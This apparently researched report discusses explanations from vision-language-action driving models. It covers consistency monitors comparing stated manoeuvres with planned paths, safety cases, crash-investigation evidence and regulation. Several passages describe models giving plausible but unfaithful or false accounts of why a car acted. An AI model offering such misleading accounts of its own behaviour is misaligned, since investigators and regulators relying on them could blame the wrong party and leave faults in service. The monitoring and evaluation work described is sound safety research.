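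The experiment doesn't show that the participants understood the driving software any better. The researchers told them that the cars in the videos were autonomous, but humans were driving, and the model's answers came from notes on those drivers. According to one answer, the car had come too close to the vehicle in front because its attention was on communication. That is a human driver's mistake, and believing it would not help anyone predict what a real planner would do.

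*What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a large gain in trust from a voice system based on GPT-4 that explains the car's actions and answers questions. Twenty volunteers rode in a simulator without the system, then again with it at least a day later. The share who did not trust autonomous driving fell from 47.4% to 14.2%. The study had no control group, so some of the gain could have come from volunteers being more used to the simulator on the second ride.

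The figures also have a gap. Luo and colleagues report 19 valid participants, but the percentages from the second ride fit only 14 people, of whom 2 were distrustful. If the other five were distrustful too, the share would be

$$\frac{2 + 5}{19} \approx 37\%$$

and most of the improvement would disappear.

Fluent conversation may not be enough to win trust. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), drivers talked freely with an assistant called CARA, but its human-like conversation did not establish strong trust straight away. Some treated it as a companion, and one asked whether it enjoyed its job, while others wanted to check its answers before trusting them.

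### The 60% survey

Wayve's researchers cited a survey in which 60% of people said they would trust autonomous vehicles more if they understood them better. This description matches a poll of 1,200 American adults that SurveyUSA ran in February and March 2020 for PAVE, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups that promotes public understanding of these vehicles. Another 23% in that poll said that better understanding would not increase their trust.

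The question didn't mention explanations during a ride. Almost as many people, 58%, said they would trust the vehicles more if they could ride in one. In *When2Talk*, passengers rated their trust after riding instead of predicting it, and hearing more explanations did not increase their trust.

Another result from the same poll is a better guide to safety. PAVE asked whether it was possible to own a completely driverless car. It wasn't in 2020, but 19% of all respondents thought it was. Among people whose cars had remote parking, 59% thought so, and this group also rated its knowledge of autonomous vehicles among the highest in the survey. The poll shows that people can feel well informed about these vehicles and still badly overestimate them, though it doesn't show that owning the feature caused the mistake.

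### What passengers can ask today

Some cars on sale already have talking characters, including NIO's NOMI, Mercedes-Benz's MBUX Virtual Assistant and MINI's Spike. Hardin (2026), in *The Agent Is Not Your Driver*, says these mostly handle infotainment rather than driving. Even in research, an assistant that discusses the driving is usually separate from the system that drives, and may only be able to observe that system from outside. Hardin treats an assistant built into the driving model as hypothetical.

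Hardin gives LINGO-1 as an example of a production system that explains driving from the outside, but this is doubtful because Wayve presented it as a commentator on recorded driving. According to Ingenia, Wayve's engineers could ask the car to explain its decisions by mid-2025, but passengers would be able to do so only "eventually". Nissan was due to put Wayve's software into its cars in 2027 to assist a human driver.

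Kaufman and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Tesla and Waymo had put explanation interfaces in their vehicles. Such an interface doesn't have to let anyone question the planner. The evidence up to 2026 therefore suggests that companies offer assistants and displays but don't let passengers question the driving model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Hardin's paper is a position paper that names only a few products, and carmakers can add features through software updates.

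An assistant that is separate from the driving system can still sound as if it were the driver. Hardin worries that passengers would feel betrayed if they found out it wasn't, but nobody has studied how they react. One experiment gave the driving and infotainment systems separate voices, and trust didn't change significantly. Hardin proposes telling some riders how closely the assistant is connected to the driving system and comparing their trust before and after.

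Connecting the assistant more closely to the driving system would also be risky. If a passenger complained that the car was too cautious, the assistant might pass this on as a reason to drive more aggressively. Designers would have to decide whether "Can you slow down?" is a question or a command, and what the car should do when someone asks it to speed up. While the assistant remains separate, Hardin suggests it should describe its abilities and limits more honestly. After a sudden stop, for example, it could point out the pedestrian ahead and add that it can't confirm that the car braked for them.

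## Checking the stated manoeuvre against the planned path

A passenger who hears that the car is slowing for a pedestrian can't confirm that the pedestrian was the reason. But software can check whether the planned path slows down at all, as soon as the plan exists. If a driving VLA outputs the text "stop for the red light" but plans a path that crosses the junction at a steady speed, at least one of the two is wrong. The check doesn't require knowing which one, or what the car should have done.

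Yu and colleagues, at the University of Virginia, describe this as using the text as a specification, a statement of what a system is supposed to do. Engineers normally write specifications in advance and test the system against them, but nobody can write one for every street. A driving VLA produces a new one with each plan, but it is only a candidate specification because nobody has approved it and it comes from the same model as the path.

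Comparing the stated manoeuvre with the planned path is useful even if the text did not cause the path, because a mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong. But the two can also match when both are wrong, because a VLA's text and path depend on the same camera images. Similarly, two altimeters connected to the same blocked air port can show the same wrong height.

### Which texts are fit to check against

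Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of texts and planned paths from Alpamayo-1.5 and released them as a benchmark called DriveAlignBench. The pairs come from AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that rebuilds scenes from real camera recordings. Before comparing any text with its path, annotators judged whether the text could serve as a specification. Its claims about the scene had to be true (grounded), a car following it had to create no hazard (safe), and its parts could not contradict each other (coherent).

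Fifty of the 150 texts failed, 43 of them on grounding. Most failures were therefore wrong descriptions of the road rather than reckless instructions. Of the texts about keeping the lane, 61 of 75 (81%) passed, compared with only 16 of 42 (38%) about changing lanes. A camera image shows directly that a car is in its lane. To justify a lane change, the model must also determine which lanes exist, where the route goes and whether there is a gap in the traffic.

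The annotators then compared the 100 usable texts with their paths. They called a pair inconsistent if the path contradicted the stated manoeuvre, left it out or departed from it so far that the car no longer performed it. For example, a pair was inconsistent if the path only slowed when the text called for a full stop, or sped up through a crossing when the text called for giving way. They found 26 inconsistent pairs.

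### From words and coordinates to a verdict

Software that makes the same comparison has to cope with varied wording, since "move over" and "merge right" may mean the same manoeuvre. It also has to interpret a path that is only a list of positions. The best monitor in the study works as follows:

1. It looks up the lanes around the car on a high-definition map and lists the routes the car could follow from where it is.
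2. It picks the route that the planned path fits most closely.
3. It measures how far each point of the path lies to the left or right of that route's lane centre.
4. It gives a judge model the text, these distances and a summary of the car's motion, with one point for every 0.8 seconds.
5. The judge works out which manoeuvre the text describes and scores the agreement from 1 (contradiction) to 5 (clear agreement). A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

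The second step chooses the route $j$ with the smallest total of squared distances:

$$\text{route} = \arg\min_j \sum_{k=0}^{64} e_{k,j}^2$$

where $e_{k,j}$ is the sideways distance between point $k$ of the path and the lane centre of route $j$. Because the path selects its own reference, a car that wrongly turns right could look as if it were neatly keeping to the right-turn lane. The judge should still be able to notice the turn, because its input includes how far the path and the route change direction.

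#### A bend that looks like a swerve

One text in the benchmark was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The road bent to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, almost the width of two lanes. Within its lane, however, the car moved 1.5 metres to the left, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. A judge that received only the path coordinates flagged a mismatch. When it also received the lane distances, it accepted the text and path as consistent.

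To measure the benefit over all 100 pairs, Yu and colleagues used the F1 score. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of real mismatches that the monitor catches, and F1 combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of mismatches caught, $FP$ the number of consistent pairs wrongly flagged and $FN$ the number of mismatches missed. With lane information and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 mismatches, missed 5 and wrongly flagged 4 pairs, so its F1 is 42/51, or 0.82.

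| Judge | Caught, of 26 (without → with lanes) | Wrongly flagged, of 74 (without → with lanes) | F1 (without → with lanes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 → 21 | 15 → 4 | 0.61 → 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 → 21 | 16 → 7 | 0.62 → 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 → 23 | 28 → 16 | 0.58 → 0.71 |
| Jev 1.14 | 21 → 23 | 28 → 22 | 0.56 → 0.65 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did better with lane information than Opus 5.5 did without it. Some of the improvement may come from changes to the scoring instructions and examples, which the researchers also adapted when they added the lane data. The method also needs a detailed map, which some end-to-end driving systems lack.

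A simpler monitor used fixed rules instead of a judge. It looked up about 200 phrases in a dictionary, converted the path into labels such as "accelerate", and required an exact match. Its F1 was 0.38, lower than the 0.41 a monitor would score by flagging every pair. Yu and colleagues modelled the rules on the published description of the consistency check in Alpamayo-R1's training, though NVIDIA's own version may work better.

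The judges' remaining mistakes came partly from taking words too literally. Qwen3.5-4B rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second. It also rejected a text about keeping distance from the vehicle ahead because the car sped up slightly, from 9.3 to 10.2 metres per second. Annotators found that text consistent with the motion, but the judge couldn't check the distance because its input described only the car's own motion, not the gap to the vehicle ahead. At a zebra crossing, a monitor like this could confirm that the car slows, but not that it leaves the pedestrian enough room. Like a consistency reward, it also can't check the stated reason.

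### How often a mismatch is dangerous

The annotators also marked whether each path would create a hazard if the car followed it. For the 100 usable texts, the results were:

| | Path unsafe | Path safe |
|---|---|---|
| Text and path inconsistent | 7 | 19 |
| Text and path consistent | 2 | 72 |

Of the 26 paths that didn't match their text, 7 were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 that did match (3%). Overall, 9% of the paths were unsafe, so a path that doesn't match its text is about three times as likely to be unsafe as the average path, though it is still probably safe.

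The numbers are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the nine unsafe paths were scattered at random, seven or more would fall among the 26 mismatches about once in a thousand tries. Labelling errors are a greater worry, because one annotator labelled most of the pairs and a second checked only ten, though they agreed on consistency and safety for all ten. The annotators were also supposed to ignore the text when judging safety, but they could see it. If they had called two of the seven unsafe mismatches consistent, the percentages would be 21% and 5%.

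With lane information, the monitor caught all seven unsafe mismatches whichever judge it used. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, it raised 25 alarms, 18 of them for safe paths. Only four of those 18 were errors in comparing the text with the path. The other 14 were real but harmless mismatches, so a better judge would not remove them.

Two monitors that don't use the text did worse. One, which raises an alarm when another road user is within two seconds' reach of the car, caught four of the nine unsafe paths and wrongly flagged 33 safe ones. The other detects unusual camera images, and its better version caught three and wrongly flagged 16. Yu and colleagues describe both monitors as simple reference points, because the simulator doesn't provide the traffic-light states and road boundaries that stronger safety monitors need.

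All of these results depend on people first removing the unreliable texts. The full set of 150 pairs had 17 unsafe paths, eight of which came with texts that the annotators had set aside. The monitor is therefore known to have caught seven of the 17. It might have flagged some of those eight, but the researchers did not test it on them. In a moving car nobody would screen the texts, and software that did so would have to recognise false claims about the road, which is harder than comparing a sentence with a path.

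Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, not to represent ordinary driving, and they tested only one model in one simulator. The rates could be quite different on a normal commute or for the newer Alpamayo 2 Super.

### When text and path agree on a bad plan

Two of the nine unsafe paths matched their texts, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have missed them. To get more dangerous examples, the Virginia researchers ran Alpamayo-1.5 in 117 hazardous or unusual scenes and selected 15 unsafe paths with usable texts. Five of these also matched their texts. Depending on the judge, the monitors with lane information flagged between 7 and 10 of the 15, and it was no longer clear that lane information helped. Human annotators also agreed less on these scenes, with a second annotator initially accepting only 13 of 19 texts as reliable.

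*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) shows that a model's text and path can agree even when the plan is bad. In one AlpaSim scene, the text specified a lane change that was not available on that road, and the path followed the text away from the route of the recorded drive. In another, the text was correct, but the path ran far ahead of the recorded car's position. A sentence about a manoeuvre rarely specifies speed or distance, so a path can match it and still be a poor plan.

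To fix this, they adjust how strongly the text steers the path at each step of generating the path. A weight of 0 removes the text's influence, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 2 amplifies the influence. In both scenes, their trained version reduced the influence. That could also make the path disagree with the text, so a consistency monitor might flag a plan that had just improved.

In a more serious example, the Uber simulator test, Alpamayo-1.5 followed a false text saying the road was clear and hit a pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a model that follows its text is easier to explain but also acts on the text's mistakes. They suggest catching false statements before these reach the part of the model that plans the path.

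### Other alarms

A monitor for speed alone can be very simple. Zhang and colleagues note that the fixed rule they use for their say-do gap could also detect violations while the car is driving, although they did not do this in their results.

How often such a rule would raise an alarm depends heavily on its categories. With four categories (stopping, slowing, keeping speed and accelerating), MindDrive's gap was 83.5%. With only two, yielding (slowing or stopping) and not yielding, it was 19.8%. The two-category rule misses the difference between slowing and stopping, but it is more practical because an alarm that sounds on most frames is useless.

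Timing makes this check harder because the text lags behind the braking, as Nguyen and colleagues found. In the Uber tests with a pedestrian crossing the road, Alpamayo-1.5's stated speed change agreed with its action 94% of the time at more than 20 metres from the pedestrian, but 47% of the time within 10 metres. A monitor that didn't account for the lag would raise most of its alarms close to the pedestrian, when the car had already responded.

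If the software discards any path that doesn't match the text and generates another, it can hide an error, because the text may be the part that is wrong. The text was wrong in 71% of MindDrive's conflicts on recorded driving. A new path chosen to fit a wrong text would match it, so the check would no longer detect the error. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* mentions earlier work that filters actions in this way.

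Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested an alarm that sounds when disturbed images change Alpamayo-R1's text. It doesn't compare the text with the path. With mild noise, it caught 79% of large path deviations and gave false alarms on 4% of the other clips. It did worse with severe noise, catching 63% and giving false alarms on 27%.

Overall, 83% of its alarms were correct, which looks far better than the 28% of the Virginia monitor's alarms that concerned unsafe paths. But about 44% of the fog study's test cases counted as large deviations, while only 9% of the Virginia paths were unsafe. With the same detection and false-alarm rates and only 9% of cases to find, the share of correct alarms would be

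$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.09}{0.65 \times 0.09 + 0.10 \times 0.91} \approx 0.39$$

A large deviation from the original plan isn't necessarily unsafe. To avoid needing a clean image, Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose looking for sudden changes in the text between frames when the scene has not changed. They have not yet tested this.

### The time a check takes

Alpamayo-1.5 produces a new plan ten times a second, so a monitor that checks every plan has 100 milliseconds for each. The fixed-rule monitor needs about two milliseconds. With lane information, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash typically takes 3.75 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres. Qwen3.5-4B takes 30.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, and the same car would travel more than 400 metres in that time. Both models spend most of their time generating reasoning before they give a score.

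Jev 1.14 gives a probability for each possible score instead of writing text, and takes about 102 milliseconds. That is almost fast enough, but Jev was the least accurate of the four judges and wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 consistent pairs. Yu and colleagues did not time Opus 5.5, the most accurate judge. None of the timings come from a car's own computer, and they exclude the time needed to prepare the lane data. Jev and DeepSeek ran on remote servers, which a car can't count on reaching.

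Consecutive plans overlap by several seconds, so a monitor may not need to check all of them, but checking more often helps remove wrong alarms. In a test on 92 of the pairs, Qwen3.5-4B raised an alarm only if it flagged two plans in a row. Wrong alarms fell from 16 to 2, which raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88, but missed mismatches rose from 3 to 10, which lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60. A car would need a much faster judge to apply this rule, since the two plans are a tenth of a second apart.

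The right setting depends on what an alarm triggers. Emergency braking can cause a collision, so an alarm that triggers it has to be right nearly every time. If only a score of 1 counts as a mismatch, 77% to 88% of the alarms from the monitor with lane information are correct, depending on the judge, but the monitor catches at most 42% of mismatches. Nobody has yet let such a monitor intervene in the driving, so whether this would make a car safer is unknown.

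Engineers reviewing recordings can use the slower judges and tolerate more false alarms. On the 100 screened pairs, they would have seen seven of the nine unsafe paths by watching only the 25 pairs that Opus 5.5 flagged.

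## Explanations as evidence in safety cases and crash investigations

A consistency monitor checks one plan at a time, but to get a self-driving car approved, a company has to show that the car will be acceptably safe wherever it is allowed to drive. Companies usually do this with a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market.

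A safety case consists of claims about the car or the company, evidence in the form of test results and records, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. Good evidence can still support a claim weakly. For example, a thousand perfect stops on a dry test track are weak evidence that a car will stop safely on wet streets.

### A short case for the zebra crossing

Suppose the main claim is that, on the streets of one city at up to 50 km/h, the car gives way to pedestrians at zebra crossings at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. (According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the United Nations' draft rules compare cars with the same kind of driver.) A much simplified case might look like this:

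| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows what could make the car fail to give way | Collision records, expert reviews, recorded drives | Sources this different are unlikely to miss the same hazard |
| The car detects people at the kerb | Detection rates by distance, light and weather | The test clips cover the conditions in the main claim |
| The planner gives way to them | Closed-loop simulation, track trials, supervised road driving | Results from the simulator match those from the track |
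| A planning error rarely ends in a collision | Tests of a separate emergency-braking system | The braking system doesn't share the planner's faults |
| The company will find and fix what it missed | Monitoring of cars in service | Failures show up in the data before they become common |

The law firm Shoosmiths' guide *UN automated driving regulation* says that no single validation method is enough, so companies have to combine simulation, controlled tests and real driving.

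The claim about the planner is about how often something happens, so it needs counting. If the planner fails to give way with probability $p$, and encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ encounters is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To be 95% confident that the car fails less than once in 10,000 encounters, the company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. Explanations can't reduce that number, because a car that fails once in a thousand encounters could give correct and even faithful explanations of the other 999.

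Good answers don't predict good planning either, as Chembu and colleagues found.

### Where answers could help

The model's answers are easiest to justify as a way of finding hazards. If engineers ask "What could go wrong here?" about thousands of clips, and one answer mentions a child hidden behind a delivery van, they can add that situation to the tests. It is worth testing even if the answer is wrong about the clip. But engineers shouldn't remove a hazard from their list of hazards because the model didn't mention it.

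Using answers to show that the car understood a scene is more demanding. The answers have to be correct, with their accuracy measured on a representative sample, and they have to come from the perception that the planner uses. Even then, they support the claim about detection, not the one about giving way. Motional's planner, for example, would have hit a cyclist whom the perception module had detected.

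A company sorting failures can use an explanation as a hint about which clips to watch first, but the explanation needs to be faithful if the company uses it to decide which team has to fix the fault. A wrong attribution could lead the company to record the fault as repaired while it is still in the car. An explanation of an incident has to be both correct and faithful because other people will rely on it to decide what caused the harm.

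#### Wayve's view

In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall said that Wayve can't simply add more data "and hope that hallucinations go away". He said it needs a functionally safe architecture for which it can build "a robust behavioral safety case". The word "behavioral" suggests that the case would depend on what the car does rather than on what anyone can read inside the network.

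Kendall also thought it naive to expect that anyone could trace a complex intelligent machine's behaviour to a single line of code or any other single cause. Later in the interview he imagined regulators and engineers talking to the system to diagnose its behaviour or "get it to explain its reasoning".

These two positions are compatible only if the regulator treats the car's answer as a starting point. If no single thing caused the car to brake, an answer that names one cause is incomplete. Engineers can still test whether a particular pedestrian affected the car's decision, even if nobody can interpret the network. The interview doesn't cover such a test or how Wayve would use answers in its safety case.

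#### Do decisions respond to human reasons?

CARE-Drive, the test with the cyclist and the double solid lines, could support a different kind of claim, that a system's behaviour responds to the reasons people consider relevant, such as safety, legality and the comfort of others. Suryana and colleagues developed the test to examine this requirement, which comes from meaningful human control, a philosophical account of responsibility for automated systems.

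The researchers tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with still images from a simulator and a written description of the traffic. They took their list of 13 kinds of human reasons from interviews with experts. In the first scene the opposite lane was empty, and most experts had recommended overtaking despite the lines. The table shows how often each model chose to overtake in 30 runs.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
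|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, with step-by-step thinking | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, with both options explored | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Suryana and colleagues say they don't claim a causal relationship between reasons and decisions. This is slightly too modest about the prompt's effect, because adding the reasons to the prompt was an intervention, and it changed the decisions of the two larger models. But they always added all 13 reasons together, along with principles for weighing them, so the experiment can't show which part changed the decisions.

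The next stage added an oncoming car and varied the circumstances. GPT-4.1 was more likely to overtake when the oncoming car would take longer to arrive, which is reassuring. A vehicle waiting behind multiplied the odds of overtaking by 3.8. A safety assessor might object to this, since a waiting vehicle doesn't make overtaking safer. A passenger in a hurry made overtaking less likely.

The length of the explanation mattered even more. With an oncoming car 8.5 seconds away, the model that explored both options chose to overtake in 93% of runs when its explanation had no length limit, and in none when it was limited to a few sentences. The test doesn't establish which decision was right. The paper counts the 93% as agreement with experts, but the experts' recommendation was for a road without oncoming traffic. The test does show that asking for a shorter explanation can reverse a decision,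 so a company that tests a text-first model with long reasoning would have to repeat its tests if it then shortened the text to save time.

CARE-Drive is therefore useful for finding unexpected influences on a decision. Its results would be evidence about a particular car only if engineers ran it on the model that drives that car. GPT-4.1 was not controlling a vehicle in these tests. In a later simulator demonstration, GPT-4.1's decisions did control a simulated car, which followed the cyclist while it waited for each decision.

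### After a collision

Suppose a car reaches a zebra crossing without slowing and hits a pedestrian. Investigators want to know what the planner responded to in the last few seconds. They might have a reasoning trace recorded at the time, an answer generated afterwards, or the means to rerun the planner with one factor changed.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What someone has to store |
|---|---|---|
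| Reasoning trace logged at the time | Which text the model produced before the collision | The text and planned path, with times, and the model version |
| Answer generated afterwards | What a model produces when given this footage and this question | Every question and answer, the frames supplied, the model version and the random seed |
| Rerun with one factor changed | Whether that factor changed the planned path | The exact inputs, model version, settings and random seed, and the original text and path for comparison |

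A trace logged before a crash can't be influenced by knowledge of the outcome. If it reads "yield to the pedestrian" but the planned path logged with it maintains speed, investigators have good evidence that the software had detected the pedestrian and planned to drive on anyway. If the trace doesn't mention the pedestrian, they can conclude much less, because traces are short and often name only one cause. Neither trace shows that its words influenced the path.

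An answer generated the next day is the weakest of the three, because it comes from a new run, possibly of a newer model. Investigators can use it to find things to examine, but they should trim the footage to end at the moment of the decision before they ask anything.

A rerun is the only one that tests a cause. Let $f$ be the planner, $x$ the recorded inputs, $s$ the random seed and $a$ the path in the log. Investigators first run the planner with nothing changed and check that

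$$D\big(f(x, s),\, a\big) \approx 0$$

where $D$ is the distance between two paths. If the rerun doesn't reproduce the logged path, something is missing from the record, and further tests may tell them little about this collision. If it does, they change one factor to get new inputs $x'$, for example by making the pedestrian's dark coat lighter, and measure

$$D\big(f(x', s),\, f(x, s)\big)$$

They should then repeat both runs with many other seeds. The original seed shows what the planner would have done on that occasion, and the others show whether the failure was a rare result of the random numbers or something the planner would usually do.

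Even a perfect rerun of the planner covers only one planning step. It can show that the planner would have braked if the pedestrian had worn a lighter coat, but not whether the car would have stopped in time. That also depends on the brakes, the road surface and how the pedestrian would have moved, so estimating it requires a simulation with its own assumptions.

#### What the recorder has to keep

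The planner's outputs take up little space. A path of 64 pairs of numbers, like those of the Alpamayo models, needs about 512 bytes at four bytes per number. At ten plans a second, that is about 18 megabytes an hour, and short traces add little. Images take up far more. An uncompressed two-megapixel colour image is about 6 megabytes, so seven cameras recording ten images a second would fill about 6 gigabytes in 14 seconds. Compression makes this manageable, but if the recorder compresses the images after the planner has used them, the rerun gets slightly different inputs.

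Some systems carry information forward from earlier frames, and the recorder has to save that too. The log should include the commands the car carried out and any action by a separate safety system, so that investigators don't credit the planner with a stop that another system made.

The company also has to keep the old model. If it replaces the software every month and deletes previous versions, no one can repeat the decision a year later, even with a complete set of recordings.

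#### A convincing account that is false

Suppose investigators ask a car's language model why the car didn't stop, and it answers, "The pedestrian stepped out suddenly and there was no time to brake." The recording shows the pedestrian stepping out, but they had already been visible at the kerb for three seconds, and a rerun shows that the planner would have kept the car at the same speed even if they had stepped out earlier. If the investigators accepted the answer, they would blame the pedestrian and leave the fault in every other car with the same software.

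A false account could also harm the company. "I did not see the pedestrian" sounds like an admission that the cameras or perception software failed, when the fault may lie in the planner. The first person makes this worse because it sounds like witness testimony. Unlike a witness, the model producing the answer can't remember the event and has only the material somebody gave it. Cross-examination doesn't help much, because repeated answers from one model aren't independent.

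If the software picks words partly at random, a company could also ask it the same question 20 times and submit the most favourable answer. A court should therefore see every prompt and answer, and treat the answers as the output of a tool that needs testing.

### What the rules require

By late 2026, the main official frameworks were moving towards safety cases and recorded data. Judging by their published summaries and main provisions, none required a car to explain its decisions in words as a condition of approval.

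| Rules | Safety case | Recorded data | Explanations from the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation (not yet in force) | Required | Required | Not a listed requirement |
| EU type approval | Documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk | Event data recorder required | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Act leaves detailed evidence to regulations | The Act leaves the details to regulations | No |
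| US federal policy | Not required | Reports of certain crashes | No |

#### The United Nations

On 24 June 2026, a vehicle-standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted global rules for automated driving systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two versions. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, which recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group of countries, including the United States and China, which each decide whether to turn it into law.

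After the vote, the United Nations (2026) issued a notice, dated 30 July, giving countries six months to object to the binding version, draft Regulation 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, monitoring in service and a safety management system (the company's processes for finding and controlling risks). Inside Global Tech also lists requirements for how the car interacts with its users. These cover matters such as handing over control and preventing misuse, but not answering questions such as "Why did you slow down?"

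The recorder is called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal to set the interval for recording images in the Global Technical Regulation at seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. A car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in the seven seconds before the event, which is probably enough to include the decision at a zebra crossing. The interval would be too short for a system like AD-Memo, whose notes can reach back ten seconds, unless the recorder also saved the notes. The summary mentions neither reasoning traces nor random seeds, so a recorder could satisfy such a rule without making an exact rerun possible.

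#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how fully automated vehicles get type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle design in the EU. It requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Regulation 2019/2144, the broader law it implements, requires event data recorders in automated vehicles. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the UN Regulation to these rules soon after its adoption.

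Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard applies to how a car drives, so a car could meet it without being able to explain its decisions.

The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to assign blame. The responsible companies commit an offence if they give regulators false or misleading information relevant to safety, so they have good reason to test a car's own answer before submitting it as the cause of a crash. Much of the detail depends on later regulations. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes British work on the UN recorder, intended to help regulators investigate incidents and check a company's safety claims against what happens on the road.

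#### The United States

As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule in force for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report certain crashes, but that order doesn't require them to submit a safety case before a car goes on the road.

This could change. In January 2026 NHTSA published the UN template for comment and asked, in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, how the US position on the template might relate to future domestic action. For a UN meeting in October, NHTSA submitted a paper listing potential chapters on safety cases and on data monitoring and reporting, though these are still some way from becoming legal requirements (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

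### Would explanations make approval easier?

The case for accepting explanations as evidence is strongest for end-to-end models, because their makers can't show an assessor a written rule for zebra crossings. The UN rules let companies choose much of their evidence, so they seem free to include explanations. An assessor who could question the system, as Kendall imagines, might examine hundreds of unusual scenes in an afternoon and then ask for proper tests of the worrying ones.

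The objection is that assessors would be judging the language model's explanations instead of the planner's behavior. A company could train its model to give better answers about pedestrians without changing how the planner treats them, and the answers might reassure an assessor more than the car's driving justifies. Suryana and colleagues warn of misplaced trust when explanations seem appropriate but have no functional connection to decisions. A company would make a stronger case by running more simulated crossings.

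The objection is right about untested answers, but explanations can still be useful. Any safety case has to extrapolate from situations the company has tested to ones it hasn't, and that depends on the real reasons for the car's decisions. Suppose the car stopped at all of 30,000 crossings, but a vehicle ahead was braking at nearly every one. Despite the excellent record, an assessor could infer little about how the car would behave on an empty road with one pedestrian. If reruns showed that the planner also slows when only the pedestrian is present, across many streets and kinds of weather, the same record would support a much broader claim. The evidence would come from the reruns, and the car's answer would at most have suggested which ones to do.
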